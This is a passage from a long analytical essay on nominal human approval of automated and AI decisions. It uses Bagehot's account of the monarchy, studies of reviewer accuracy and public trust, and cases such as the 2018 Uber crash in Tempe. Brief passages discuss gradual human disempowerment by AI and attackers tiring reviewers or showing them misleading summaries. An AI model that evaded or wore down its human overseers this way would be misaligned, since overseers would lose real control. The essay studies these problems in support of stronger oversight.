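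Better presentation does not always make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Even with Hossain and colleagues' best display, reviewers missed 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps, the same number as with the plain history.

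Skill and feedback also seem to matter. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants fixed 28% in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions performed. Practice may explain part of that improvement. Participants spent about 11 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and about 6 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

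A recent failure may make people more attentive, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second result comes from just six people, so the true difference could be much smaller. If the difference is real, someone approving the actions of a system that is nearly always right would spend most of the day less attentive.

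## Testing whether the approval makes people accept the decisions

An approver who catches few errors may still be useful in the way Bagehot's Queen was, if the approval makes people accept decisions they would otherwise resist. Bagehot's account of the monarchy suggests what an office needs to have this effect.

### How an office wins reverence

In the Standard Ebooks text of *The Monarchy*, Bagehot gives several reasons for the Queen's hold on the public, besides the fact that a single ruler is easy to picture and that she hid the real ones. Most of her subjects believed that she ruled by "God's grace", not by an Act of Parliament. She belonged to no party, so people who disagreed about politics could all be loyal to her. Royalty "seems to order, but it never seems to struggle", and it avoided making enemies because it seemed distant from business.

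A benefits officer is hardly above the dispute in this way, because they sign refusals for the office the applicant is arguing with. A judge, who belongs to neither side, is closer to the Queen's position.

Bagehot also thought an institution's age mattered. In *The Cabinet*, he wrote that the reverence a monarchy needs is a feeling that "no legislature can manufacture in any people". He compared creating a monarchy to adopting a father, and thought the United States could not have become a monarchy even if every state had agreed to it.

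Bagehot's example of a failed attempt was the grand elector, a figurehead that the Abbé Sieyès proposed for France after the Revolution. Sieyès copied the office from constitutional monarchy and offered it to Napoleon, who replied that he did not wish to be fattened in idleness. Bagehot thought Napoleon was the worst possible candidate because he was the most active man in France. He also thought the office would have failed with anyone in it, because it was "too novel and artificial to get reverence for itself".

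Bagehot's own history of the Crown complicates this. Parliament gave the throne to the House of Hanover by statute, passing over people with better claims by descent, and under George I and George II the old religious loyalty gave the Crown no support. That loyalty returned when George III succeeded in 1760, after 46 years of Hanoverian rule. The public eventually gave the new family the respect it had always given the ancient office.

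This suggests that an organisation would gain little dignity from creating a post called "AI oversight officer", at least for many years. It would do better to ask a doctor, a judge or a commanding officer to approve the system's proposals, because the public already respects those offices. Experiments can test whether that respect survives when the work becomes approving a system's proposals.

### Whether doctors keep their respect

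A doctor's presence seems to make medical AI more acceptable. MLO's *Factors influencing public confidence in AI-driven healthcare* (2026) reports a survey of 3,000 US adults, who were 18.4% more likely to say they would book a visit with an AI if a clinician was present. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an older experiment by Longoni and others that offered people a free stress diagnosis. When a human clinician was to perform it, 40% enrolled, and when a computer was, 26% did, although both groups received the same information about accuracy.

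However, associating a doctor with AI also makes people respect the doctor less. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors. The advertisements either did not mention AI or said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. On a five-point scale, trustworthiness averaged 3.88 without AI and between 3.61 and 3.66 with it. People also rated the AI-using doctors as less competent and less empathic, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. These effects were fairly small (0.16 to 0.41 standard deviations), but they appeared even when the advertisement mentioned only administrative use.

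How the doctor uses the AI affects people's trust in the decisions. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked people in Germany to imagine four eye examinations. In their first experiment, with 489 participants, trust averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features of the images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. In the second, with 570 participants, a suggested diagnosis reduced trust if the doctor looked at it alongside the images, but not if the doctor had assessed the images first.

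Participants therefore cared whether the doctor had judged independently, which a nominal approver does not do. The vignettes made the doctor's independence obvious, though, and a real patient would usually have to take it on trust. Willingness to follow the medical advice also did not differ significantly between the two kinds of AI support, so people may trust a decision less and still follow it.

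These results may not carry over to judges and commanding officers, whom people usually have to obey whether they trust them or not. But it does seem to matter who the human is. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people about the algorithmic enforcement of policies and identified the decision-maker's profile as one of three features that shape how people see human intervention.

### Seeming to be in the loop

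Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, separate two questions that discussions of human oversight usually combine: whether a human is in the loop, and whether one appears to be. They count a human as being in the loop only if that person has some meaningful influence over particular cases. The two questions give four combinations:

| | A human has real influence | No human has real influence |
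|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to have influence** | "Manifest humanity", such as a doctor who uses a scan to reach a diagnosis | "Skeuomorphic humanity", such as a clerk who cannot depart from a script |
| **No human appears to have influence** | "Faux automation", such as a receipt scanner that secretly relies on human typists | "Full automation", such as a lottery |

A nominal approver is well described as a skeuomorph, a design feature that once had a function and survives as an ornament, like the shutter click of a phone camera. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of a clerk at a US motor vehicle office who tells a driver that the insurance card must be on paper. The driver expects a good argument to help because the clerk is human, but the clerk has no authority to make an exception.

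They see some value in such ornaments. A human can soften terrible news, and familiar rituals help people get used to a new technology. Appearances can also support an institution's legitimacy. American judges must withdraw from a case even if they only seem partial, because the public might otherwise lose faith in the courts. This is close to Bagehot's argument for the dignified parts of a constitution.

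Their main worry for the individual is that the human is a "bait-and-switch". People who think a person has judged their case may feel reassured, and discover only when they object that nobody can change the outcome. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a psychologists' overview, helps explain why they feel reassured. People tend to think a human will consider their circumstances, can explain the decision, and might be persuaded to change it. Even a purely symbolic human can make an AI decision feel more familiar, much as a picture of a credit card makes paying by phone feel more familiar. A nominal approver can provide that familiarity, but not the consideration, explanation or chance of a different outcome that people expect.

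Brennan-Marquez and colleagues worry that the public cannot debate whether to automate a kind of decision if it does not know that someone has already automated it. This directly opposes Bagehot, who thought the Crown's disguise was useful because most people would "almost tremble" if they knew how near they were to elective government.

Even so, exposing the mismatch would not settle what should replace it. The ideal system might be openly automated or have a real human decision-maker, and people who want a human to decide may still disagree about which human and at what stage. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also allow that the mismatch is sometimes ideal, as with a care robot whose human manner comforts an elderly patient. The care robot seems a poor model for a benefits office, where applicants need a correct decision more than comfort.

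Faux automation causes different problems. Users of the expenses app Expensify were dismayed to learn that contract workers, not software, were reading their receipts. Hidden human work can expose private information and conceal low pay. It also leads people to blame an algorithm for mistakes that humans made. Google's telephone assistant, Duplex, combined both mismatches. It imitated a human voice, but in 2019 Google admitted that a human had started about a quarter of its calls.

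This matters to an inspector examining a nominal approval step, because someone other than the official approver may be doing the checking. In the benefits office, a contractor's staff might be correcting misread payslips before files reach the officer. The officer's signature would still be a formality, but the system would not be fully automated.

### What applicants value

*Strange Loops* is a conceptual argument, but recent experiments have measured how much a human's presence reassures people. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers to make eight choices, each between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who decided, how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants, and whether they offered safeguards such as an appeal, so the experiment could estimate each feature's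 effect separately.

Applicants were about 29 percentage points more likely to choose a system in which the AI made suggestions and a human decided than one in which the AI decided alone. An appeal to a human raised the likelihood by 16 points, the option of a human evaluation from the start by 13, and an independent bias audit by 7. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points, so applicants valued a human decision about as much as a large improvement in accuracy.

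The advantage of human involvement was 28.5 points when the AI wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 points at 20%, and 23.9 points at 30%. If applicants wanted a human only to correct the AI's mistakes, the advantage should have grown with the error rate. Wang and colleagues think applicants may partly value procedure for its own sake, as a sign of respect. They note that their experiment cannot rule out other explanations, such as doubts about whether appeals work in a system that makes many errors.

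A more troubling result comes from the systems in which the AI screened applicants first and a human then decided among those who passed. Nobody reviewed the applications that the AI rejected, yet this arrangement still added about 26 points, nine-tenths as much as a human who could consider everyone. This is some evidence that a human can win acceptance from people whose outcomes that human cannot change. It is not conclusive, because the human did make some of the decisions, and applicants had to infer from a short on-screen description that nobody would read the rejected applications.

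The job seekers also distinguished between approving of a system and putting up with it. On five-point scales, they rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI at 3.24, but the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85. An organisation that judges acceptance of its decisions by the number of applications or the absence of complaints could easily overestimate it. This is a particular problem for a benefits office, because its applicants cannot apply elsewhere.

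Some studies find that involving a human has little or no effect. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on loan decisions by Yurrita and others, in which adding a human supervisor did not affect how fair people thought the process was. Wang and colleagues suggest that their own result differed partly because they described a human who decides, while the loan applicants read about one who supervises. If they are right, people could find "an officer decided your claim" far more reassuring in a letter than "an officer oversees the system".

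A human can even make a process seem less fair. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) reviews a survey in which students rated university admission by an algorithm as fairer than admission by a committee. In another study, Black participants preferred traffic cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local force employed few Black officers. People will judge an approver by the institution's reputation, and some of them may have good reason to prefer a machine.

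### The public, regulators and the approver

Most of these studies asked people to imagine that a decision was about them. The wider public hears about decisions that affect other people, and might judge them differently. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants whether they would want a procedure if it affected them personally and whether they would want it for the public, and the answers did not seem to differ. But participants only imagined both situations, and Wang and colleagues cite research in which people subject to a decision reacted differently from observers. A favourable opinion poll is therefore weak evidence that applicants accept the decisions.

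Human approval may also reassure regulators. According to *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026), AI governance frameworks and industry practice increasingly treat human oversight as a way to build trust. A regulator who shares this assumption may be satisfied by a written procedure, as the lower court was in the Uber case. No published experiment seems to have tested how much a human signature influences inspectors, although it would be simple to give two groups of inspectors the same file, signed for one group and unsigned for the other.

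Giving approval can also make the approver more willing to accept the decisions. Wang and colleagues describe an early finding from *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. This held even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecasts noticeably. People apparently cared more about having some control than about how much they had.

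A reject button could have the same effect on the person who has it. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* described staying in control of an AI system while deliberately paying less attention to tasks that did not seem to need it. A programmer who works alone has no public to reassure, but permission prompts may reassure the programmer, who might not otherwise let a coding agent run at all. If so, the prompts are dignified in Bagehot's sense even if they never stop a bad command, because they give the programmer the confidence to let the agent work.

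### When people learn how little the approver does

Bagehot admitted that secrecy about the Queen's powers was a defect in theory, since "every power in a popular Government ought to be known", but he thought her usefulness depended on it. AI rules that require keeping logs and notifying the people affected favour disclosure, so an approval step that relies on mystery is unlikely to stay mysterious for long.

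Secrecy did not work reliably even for the Crown. Bagehot recalls that the politician Charles James Fox described George III's hidden influence as the work of "an infernal spirit", whereas the leading Liberals of the 1860s expected history to reveal how much the country owed to Victoria and Albert. The secrecy was much the same in both reigns, and people guessed at what was hidden based on what they already believed about the monarch. Similarly, applicants who trust a benefits office may imagine a careful officer behind the signature, while those who distrust it may imagine something worse than the truth.

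The closest experimental test of disclosure comes from Hermstrüwer and Langenbach. They recruited 1,598 people in the United States and gave each of them one of four decision procedures, applied to police searches, school admissions and the placement of refugees. Participants rated how fair the procedure was from 1 to 7:

| What participants read | Average fairness |
|---|---|
| An official uses an algorithm but also analyses every case | 5.20 |
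| An official decides without an algorithm | 4.89 |
| An official usually relies on the algorithm alone and analyses some cases | 4.84 |
| An algorithm decides, and no official can override it | 4.64 |

An official who analysed every case raised the rating by 0.56 points compared with the algorithm alone, and one who usually followed the algorithm raised it by 0.20. So people who knew that the official did little still gave the procedure just over a third of that increase. The rating for this official did not differ significantly from the rating for an official who decided without an algorithm.

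This is encouraging for an office that wants to be honest, but it applies only to some approval steps. The official in the experiment had discretion and analysed some cases. A benefits officer who read 90 of the 1,200 files properly and signed the rest on the system's recommendation would fit that description quite well. An officer who spent eighteen seconds on each file would not, and people might well rate that procedure no higher than the algorithm alone.

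In medicine, more AI involvement also meant less trust. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment by Chen and Cui with 1,762 American adults. Trust was highest when the doctor was described as not using AI, and lowest when the doctor was described as using it "extensively".

Both experiments gave different groups different descriptions from the start, so no participant first believed that a human had considered their case and then found out otherwise. No published experiment seems to have measured the effect of such a discovery, which people would make if a newspaper reported the eighteen seconds. People who felt deceived would probably lose more trust than people who had always known, and they might also come to distrust decisions that an officer had really examined.

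The benefits office could measure part of this effect with its own letters. Suppose it refuses 300 applicants a day, or 6,000 over twenty working days. It could send the usual signed letter to half of them, chosen at random, and send the other half the same letter with a truthful sentence added, saying that a computer system proposed the decision and an officer spent less than half a minute on it. If 300 people in the first group appealed and 360 in the second, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The office could also ask a sample of each group what they thought the officer had done, because the signature can reassure only people who notice it.

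The comparison would measure how much acceptance depends on a mistaken belief about the officer. It would not show what a signature adds to a letter that describes the officer's role accurately. Testing that would require unsigned letters and perhaps a change in the law. The office should also track the outcomes of the appeals, because a low number of appeals may mean only that people have given up. If a fifth of the 60 additional appeals succeeded, twelve people would get a benefit they would probably have missed if they had read the usual letter.

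## Finding who decides and who takes the blame

An office that told applicants about the officer's eighteen seconds would also have to tell them who made the decision instead. "A computer system" would be only part of the answer, because people decided what the system should look for, when it should propose a refusal and which cases a human would see. These people can be hard to find, and they often don't take the blame when a decision goes wrong.

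### Tracing a decision

Suppose the benefits system gives each application a fraud-risk score and proposes a refusal above 0.7. A manager lowers the threshold to 0.6, which adds 60 refusals a day. An officer reviewing the proposals changes six decisions a day. The manager affects ten times as many applicants as the officer, but only the officer's name appears on the letters.

*Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner 2019) describes a similar arrangement in border searches. Software uses passenger records and social media data to estimate how likely each traveller is to be a criminal, and the police choose the probability at which they will search someone. In theory the officer at the border may ignore the result, but Wagner thinks this is very unlikely in practice, partly because the police use every search, successful or not, to check the software. He bases this on conversations with people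 who know the systems, not on a count of searches. Some officers can adjust the software afterwards, so they have more influence over future searches than over the current one.

Which cases reach a human can matter as much as the threshold. In Wagner's account of Facebook, software decided which posts a moderator would see, based partly on the number of complaints. Even a moderator with full authority to remove posts could not remove one that the software didn't show them.

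An inspector can look for several powers separately, since different people may hold them:

| Power | Who might hold it in the benefits office | What would show this |
|---|---|---|
| Building the system | A software supplier | The contract, and records of who chose the data and the goal |
| Setting thresholds | A manager or the supplier | A log of changes, with the number of decisions each one altered |
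| Setting defaults | Whoever designed the officer's screen | What happens to a file if the officer does nothing |
| Writing permission rules | The head of the office | The list of decisions that skip the officer or need a second signature |
| Switching the system off | Possibly nobody in the office | The date and result of the last attempt |

A programmer who uses a coding agent alone may hold the last two powers personally, but the agent's developer still chose the defaults.

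The office could compare these powers by rerunning last month's applications with one setting changed at a time and counting the decisions that change. This applies Bagehot's removal test to the people behind the system. The test may not single out one person. If the supplier chose the data, a manager chose the threshold and a lawyer wrote the rules, each can truthfully say that the others contributed to a wrongful refusal. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this "the problem of many hands".

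### Why Bagehot accepted the Cabinet's power

Bagehot did not object to hidden power in itself. He observed in *The Cabinet* that the Cabinet met in secret, normally kept no official minutes, and had never been described both vividly and authentically. He accepted this because the House of Commons in effect chose the Cabinet and could dismiss it. He called the Cabinet "a board of control chosen by the legislature" and wrote that the Commons "seats and unseats ministries, from day to day".

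The Commons used this power. Voters elected one Parliament specifically to support Lord Palmerston, and it removed him in less than two years. Bagehot considered Lord Aberdeen's Cabinet exceptionally able but unsuited to war, and during the Crimean War the country replaced it with one under Palmerston. The Cabinet, in turn, could dissolve Parliament and appeal to the voters.

Bagehot contrasted this with the United States, where a president stayed in office for a fixed term whatever happened and responsibility was harder to locate. If taxes brought in too little, the Treasury Secretary might have failed to persuade a committee chairman, the chairman to persuade the committee, or the committee to persuade Congress. He asked "whom can you abolish" and found only the legislature, which was too large to punish and would have had to punish itself.

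Bagehot also thought that the power to dismiss a government made people pay attention to it. The English followed debates in Parliament because a debate could bring down a ministry, while Americans had little reason to read long articles that could change nothing. Similarly, staff will probably not spend much time on an audit report about an AI system's errors if nobody who reads it can change the system.

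Dismissing a Cabinet was practical because other politicians were ready to take over. The benefits office has nothing ready to replace its system. If it switched the system off, its one officer could decide 90 of the 1,200 daily cases properly, and 5,550 applicants would be waiting by the end of the first week. The head of the office may therefore have the legal right to stop the system but be unable to exercise that right. Returning to an earlier version or a higher threshold would be easier, if someone had kept the old version and tested it.

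It also matters who can remove the system. Applicants did not choose it, and their only way to remove it may be through an election and a minister. That route is slow but it exists, as when the Dutch government resigned in January 2021 over the childcare benefits scandal. A company's customers can sometimes leave, but a job applicant whom several employers screen with the same software has nowhere else to apply.

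### Presidents who sign what others decide

The fullest modern use of Bagehot's distinction concerns American national security. In *National Security and Double Government*, Glennon (2014) argues that the president, Congress and the courts have become the dignified part of the US constitution in this field. The efficient part is a network of several hundred officials who run the military, intelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement agencies. Glennon calls them Trumanites because their institutions took shape under President Truman. He describes presidential control of security policy as "nominal".

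His main evidence is how little changed when Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush. Obama had forcefully criticised Bush's policies as a candidate, and he ended torture. But his administration kept the Guantánamo prison open, still claimed the power to hold suspects without trial, and continued or expanded much of the surveillance. It launched six times as many drone strikes in Pakistan as Bush's had. A former CIA lawyer said that, apart from interrogation, the new administration "changed virtually nothing" in the agency's existing programmes. Many senior officials served under both presidents, including the defence secretary, Robert Gates, and the FBI director, Robert Mueller.

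Glennon thinks these officials responded openly to the incentives of their jobs rather than plotting to take power. He also doubts that Victorian ministers deliberately deceived the public, since few Britons can have believed that the Queen governed, and large groups keep secrets badly. This makes his version of Bagehot easier to apply to AI, because an approval step can become nominal without anyone intending it, when each person does what their job rewards.

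Glennon's critics reply that presidents do have real power. *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* calls the theory only partly correct and points to policies on Iran, Israel and Cuba that the White House actually led. Bob, in *Shadow Government and the Eclipse of Democracy*, a largely favourable review of Glennon's later book, notes that Harry Truman dismissed General MacArthur and Obama dismissed General McChrystal. He also finds it hard to tell who belongs to which part of the government. Before the Iraq war, the pressure came from above, with Bush's officials pushing CIA analysts for intelligence that would support an invasion.

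Continuity between two presidents is weak evidence for the same reason that a low refusal rate is. Obama may have been unable to change the policies, or he may have read the secret briefings and come to agree with them. The sixfold rise in drone strikes could even suggest that he made his own choices. Glennon also argues that the network sometimes loses and that its losses help preserve the illusion of presidential control, so it is hard to say what would count against his theory.

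The war in Afghanistan is better evidence, because the president wanted something and could not get it. Bob recounts from Glennon's book that Obama complained that military leaders had offered him only their own preferred option for sending more troops. They had made the alternatives look absurd, and top officers threatened to resign together if he refused. An approver whose screen shows one sensible proposal and two hopeless ones is in a similar position. To find out who decides, an inspector should therefore check what happened when the approver wanted a different result.

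### Humans as figureheads

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, applies the comparison with monarchy to all of humanity. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he asked how kings who had once owned everything and held absolute power became figureheads with little freedom to act. He feared that humans could become a "useless head of state" over a machine economy they did not understand.

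The argument comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Duvenaud co-wrote. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work, so they must keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work, the second reason disappears and the first weakens, even if no AI system rebels, because strikes lose their force and people have less money to spend.

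Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, with companies that insist on strict human oversight losing business to companies that give AI systems more freedom. People's loss of influence in one area would then lead to losses in another, as firms that had replaced their workers used their wealth to influence governments. Duvenaud added that politicians of every party would promise to keep humans in the loop, but that competitive pressure would make these promises ineffective. His estimate of a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 is a personal judgement, not a result from the paper.

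Wiblin's objection was the strongest: if humans own the AI systems, the profits go to humans, who would be richer and in a sense more powerful than ever. Duvenaud replied that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He also doubted that anyone would respect the property rights of people who neither produced anything nor made the decisions. But he conceded that the outcome was "definitely not a foregone conclusion" and that humans might keep collecting a small income forever.

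The aristocrats' example does not fully answer Wiblin, because other people owned the new factories, while he supposes that humans own the new source of wealth. The monarchy is a closer example, since the Crown kept its legal title while losing control. But the Crown lost its power to other humans. Parliament could dismiss those people, and they still found the monarch useful. Bagehot's account gives no reason to expect the same treatment for a figurehead nobody needs.

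The argument about competition also applies to much smaller cases. A benefits office whose funding depends on its cost per decision has a reason to cut review time every year, and each cut may be too small to look like a decision to stop reviewing.

### When the person who signs takes the blame

In Bagehot's England, ministers answered for what the Queen signed. If a treaty turned out badly, Parliament could remove the minister who had negotiated it, and nobody blamed the Queen for signing it. A person who nominally approves an AI's actions may instead have to answer for decisions that the system and its builders effectively made.

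In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish, an anthropologist, writes mainly about how the press and public assign blame and does not address specific theories of legal liability.

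One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Managers had also put off repairing pipes that had caused trouble for weeks. Newspapers nevertheless reported the accident as human error.

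Elish's account of Air France Flight 447 shows how a rule can create a crumple zone in advance. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the plane until it fell into the Atlantic, killing 228 people. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had started to replace them on this model. Under the certification standards Elish describes, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Anything that goes wrong after that counts as the pilot's failure, even if experiments show that people handle sudden handovers badly.

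She also describes a true approval step. In 2015 Tesla proposed that drivers "sign off" on each automatic lane change by using the turn signal. This could give drivers a real chance to check the mirror, and it could also make them responsible for a manoeuvre the car had planned.

Wagner's term for rubber-stamping in an otherwise automated process is "quasi-automation". He suggests seven signs of it:

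1. The person has little time for the task.
2. The person is poorly qualified for it.
3. The person carries heavy legal liability if the system fails.
4. The person gets little support, such as psychological help for moderators who look at disturbing images.
5. The person has to adapt to the system more than the system adapts to them.
6. The person cannot see all the relevant information.
7. The person lacks the authority to change the decision, or hardly ever does so.

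Most of these signs concern whether the person can judge and refuse, but liability points to a reason why an organisation might want a powerless approver. In Wagner's border example, police officers are personally liable for mistaken searches, while no framework makes the software's developers liable for its errors. Liability is informative only when compared with control, since a surgeon carries heavy liability and also decides where to cut. The seventh sign can mislead too, as any low refusal rate can.

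Wagner attributes part of the problem to "binary liability", the assumption that either the human or the machine must be at fault. He prefers the approach of European aviation, where a regulation calls for a "just culture" in which front-line staff are not punished for errors in keeping with their training and experience, but gross negligence and deliberate violations are not tolerated.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

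On March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez's job in the driver's seat was to watch the road and take over if necessary. She was not strictly an approver, because the car did not wait for her consent, and Baum and Laux's terms would make her a switch rather than a gate. The case is nevertheless the best-documented example of how blame can fall on a system's human supervisor.

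The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at 45 mph when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never predicted her path correctly. It also could not anticipate a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

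The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. After that second, it would brake at full strength only if that could prevent the crash. Uber had also disabled the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. Vasquez looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

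Vasquez had been looking down for about five seconds. Phone records showed she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. She therefore had real power to prevent Herzberg's death, unlike an officer with eighteen seconds and no evidence.

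But Uber had made her inattention more likely and more dangerous. It had removed the second operator from its test cars. It could review video of its operators but rarely did, and it did too little to counter the loss of attention that comes from supervising a machine that usually works. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators reported that pedestrians sometimes crossed outside crosswalks. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, most of them minor, and Arizona's authorities had collected no safety information from the companies testing there.

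The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, weak state oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The board's chairman put more weight on the company, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019).

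Uber and Vasquez fared very differently under criminal law. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that Vasquez might face charges. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Yavapai County. In a letter of March 4, 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment on July 28, 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) quotes the prosecutor as saying that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that such a crash was bound to happen eventually after Uber removed the second employee.

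Uber did face some consequences. It quickly settled with Herzberg's family and took more than ninety test cars off Arizona's roads, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Eight days after the crash, the governor ordered Uber to stop testing in the state.

The conviction fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez controlled something important and failed to do her job, and even a just culture might treat watching a show at the wheel as gross negligence. The idea better fits the company's share of the blame, for which no individual faced charges. A good way to find out who controlled a system before an accident is to look at who fixes it afterwards. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, began to monitor operators' attention in real time and let Volvo's braking system work alongside its own. Vasquez could not have made any of these changes.

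### How people divide the blame

Experiments suggest that the public may judge such cases much as the Tempe police chief did. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both did, they blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that juries might therefore react too weakly to faults in automated cars.

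When an error gets past an approval step, both the system and the approver have nearly always made a mistake, since the system proposed something wrong and the approver failed to stop it. The result for cars may not carry over to offices, but if it does, adding a human signature could reduce the blame that falls on a faulty system without improving the system.

But the human does not always get the blame. Elish discusses the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose while its screen showed that it had not, so the technician gave another. Newspapers blamed the computer, and the manufacturer faced many lawsuits. Elish points out that the technicians could have learned of the fault only from patients who felt pain. The public also did not hear of the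 accidents until nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already blamed the manufacturer.

The European cases on automated decisions also went against organisations. The Amsterdam court ruled against Uber, not the members of its risk team, and the Dutch regulator fined the company. Data protection law places its duties mainly on the organisation, whereas a criminal prosecutor looks for a person whose conduct meets the definition of an offence. Who is held responsible may therefore depend as much on the kind of law as on the facts.

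Like the Therac-25's faults, a fault in the benefits system would probably come to light slowly, in this case through appeals. That would give investigators time to notice that payslips had been misread in the same way in hundreds of files. A single scandalous refusal would be more dangerous for the officer, since reporters would have one letter with the officer's name on it. To find out in advance who would be blamed, an inspector can take a past error and ask the office who was disciplined, who paid compensation and who could have stopped it from happening again. If the officer was disciplined but neither paid compensation nor could have prevented a repeat, the office is using its approver as a moral crumple zone.

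## Choosing what to do with a nominal approval

An organisation that finds one of its approvals is nominal has four main choices. It can restore the approver's power to refuse, move the check elsewhere, turn the approver into an adviser, or abolish the step and say openly that a computer decides. If it does nothing, the approver may keep taking the blame for errors they cannot stop.

The right choice depends on what the approval step is for. Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine possible roles for a human in the loop, from correcting errors to preserving jobs, and point out that different roles need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains decisions to the people affected must understand how the system reached them but does not need the power to change them.

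### Restoring the power to refuse

The most direct remedy is to give the approver fewer decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource and compares two hypothetical guards that refer an AI agent's risky actions to a person. Someone who is referred five actions a day reads each carefully, but someone who is referred five hundred is approving out of habit by the three-hundredth. The numbers are invented, but catch rates did fall during long sessions in the Claude Code study. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind also expects attackers to tire reviewers deliberately or show them harmless-looking summaries.

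Laboratories that screen cervical smears already work under limits of this kind. A US rule, which Roberson (2012) quotes in a public comment, allows one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and forbids laboratories to treat that maximum as a target. It also requires a supervisor to set a personal limit for each screener, based partly on rechecking 10% of the cases the screener called negative. New York State's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), has proposed a stricter limit of 80 gynaecological slides over a working day of at least eight hours, or six minutes each. Roberson notes that the federal limit predates automated screening and asks for flexibility, so a fixed limit may need revising as the tools change.

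Approvers can also make fewer, larger decisions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a unit of work and then show all its changes together, so a programmer judges one coherent change instead of forty commands. This works when the programmer can still discard the changes, but not when the agent sends emails or deletes live data along the way.

To make approvers' judgements more independent, an organisation can have them record their own view before they see the system's recommendation. Green cites evidence that this can improve decisions. However, an officer who decides every file before seeing the recommendation does the whole job by hand. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce their overreliance on AI.

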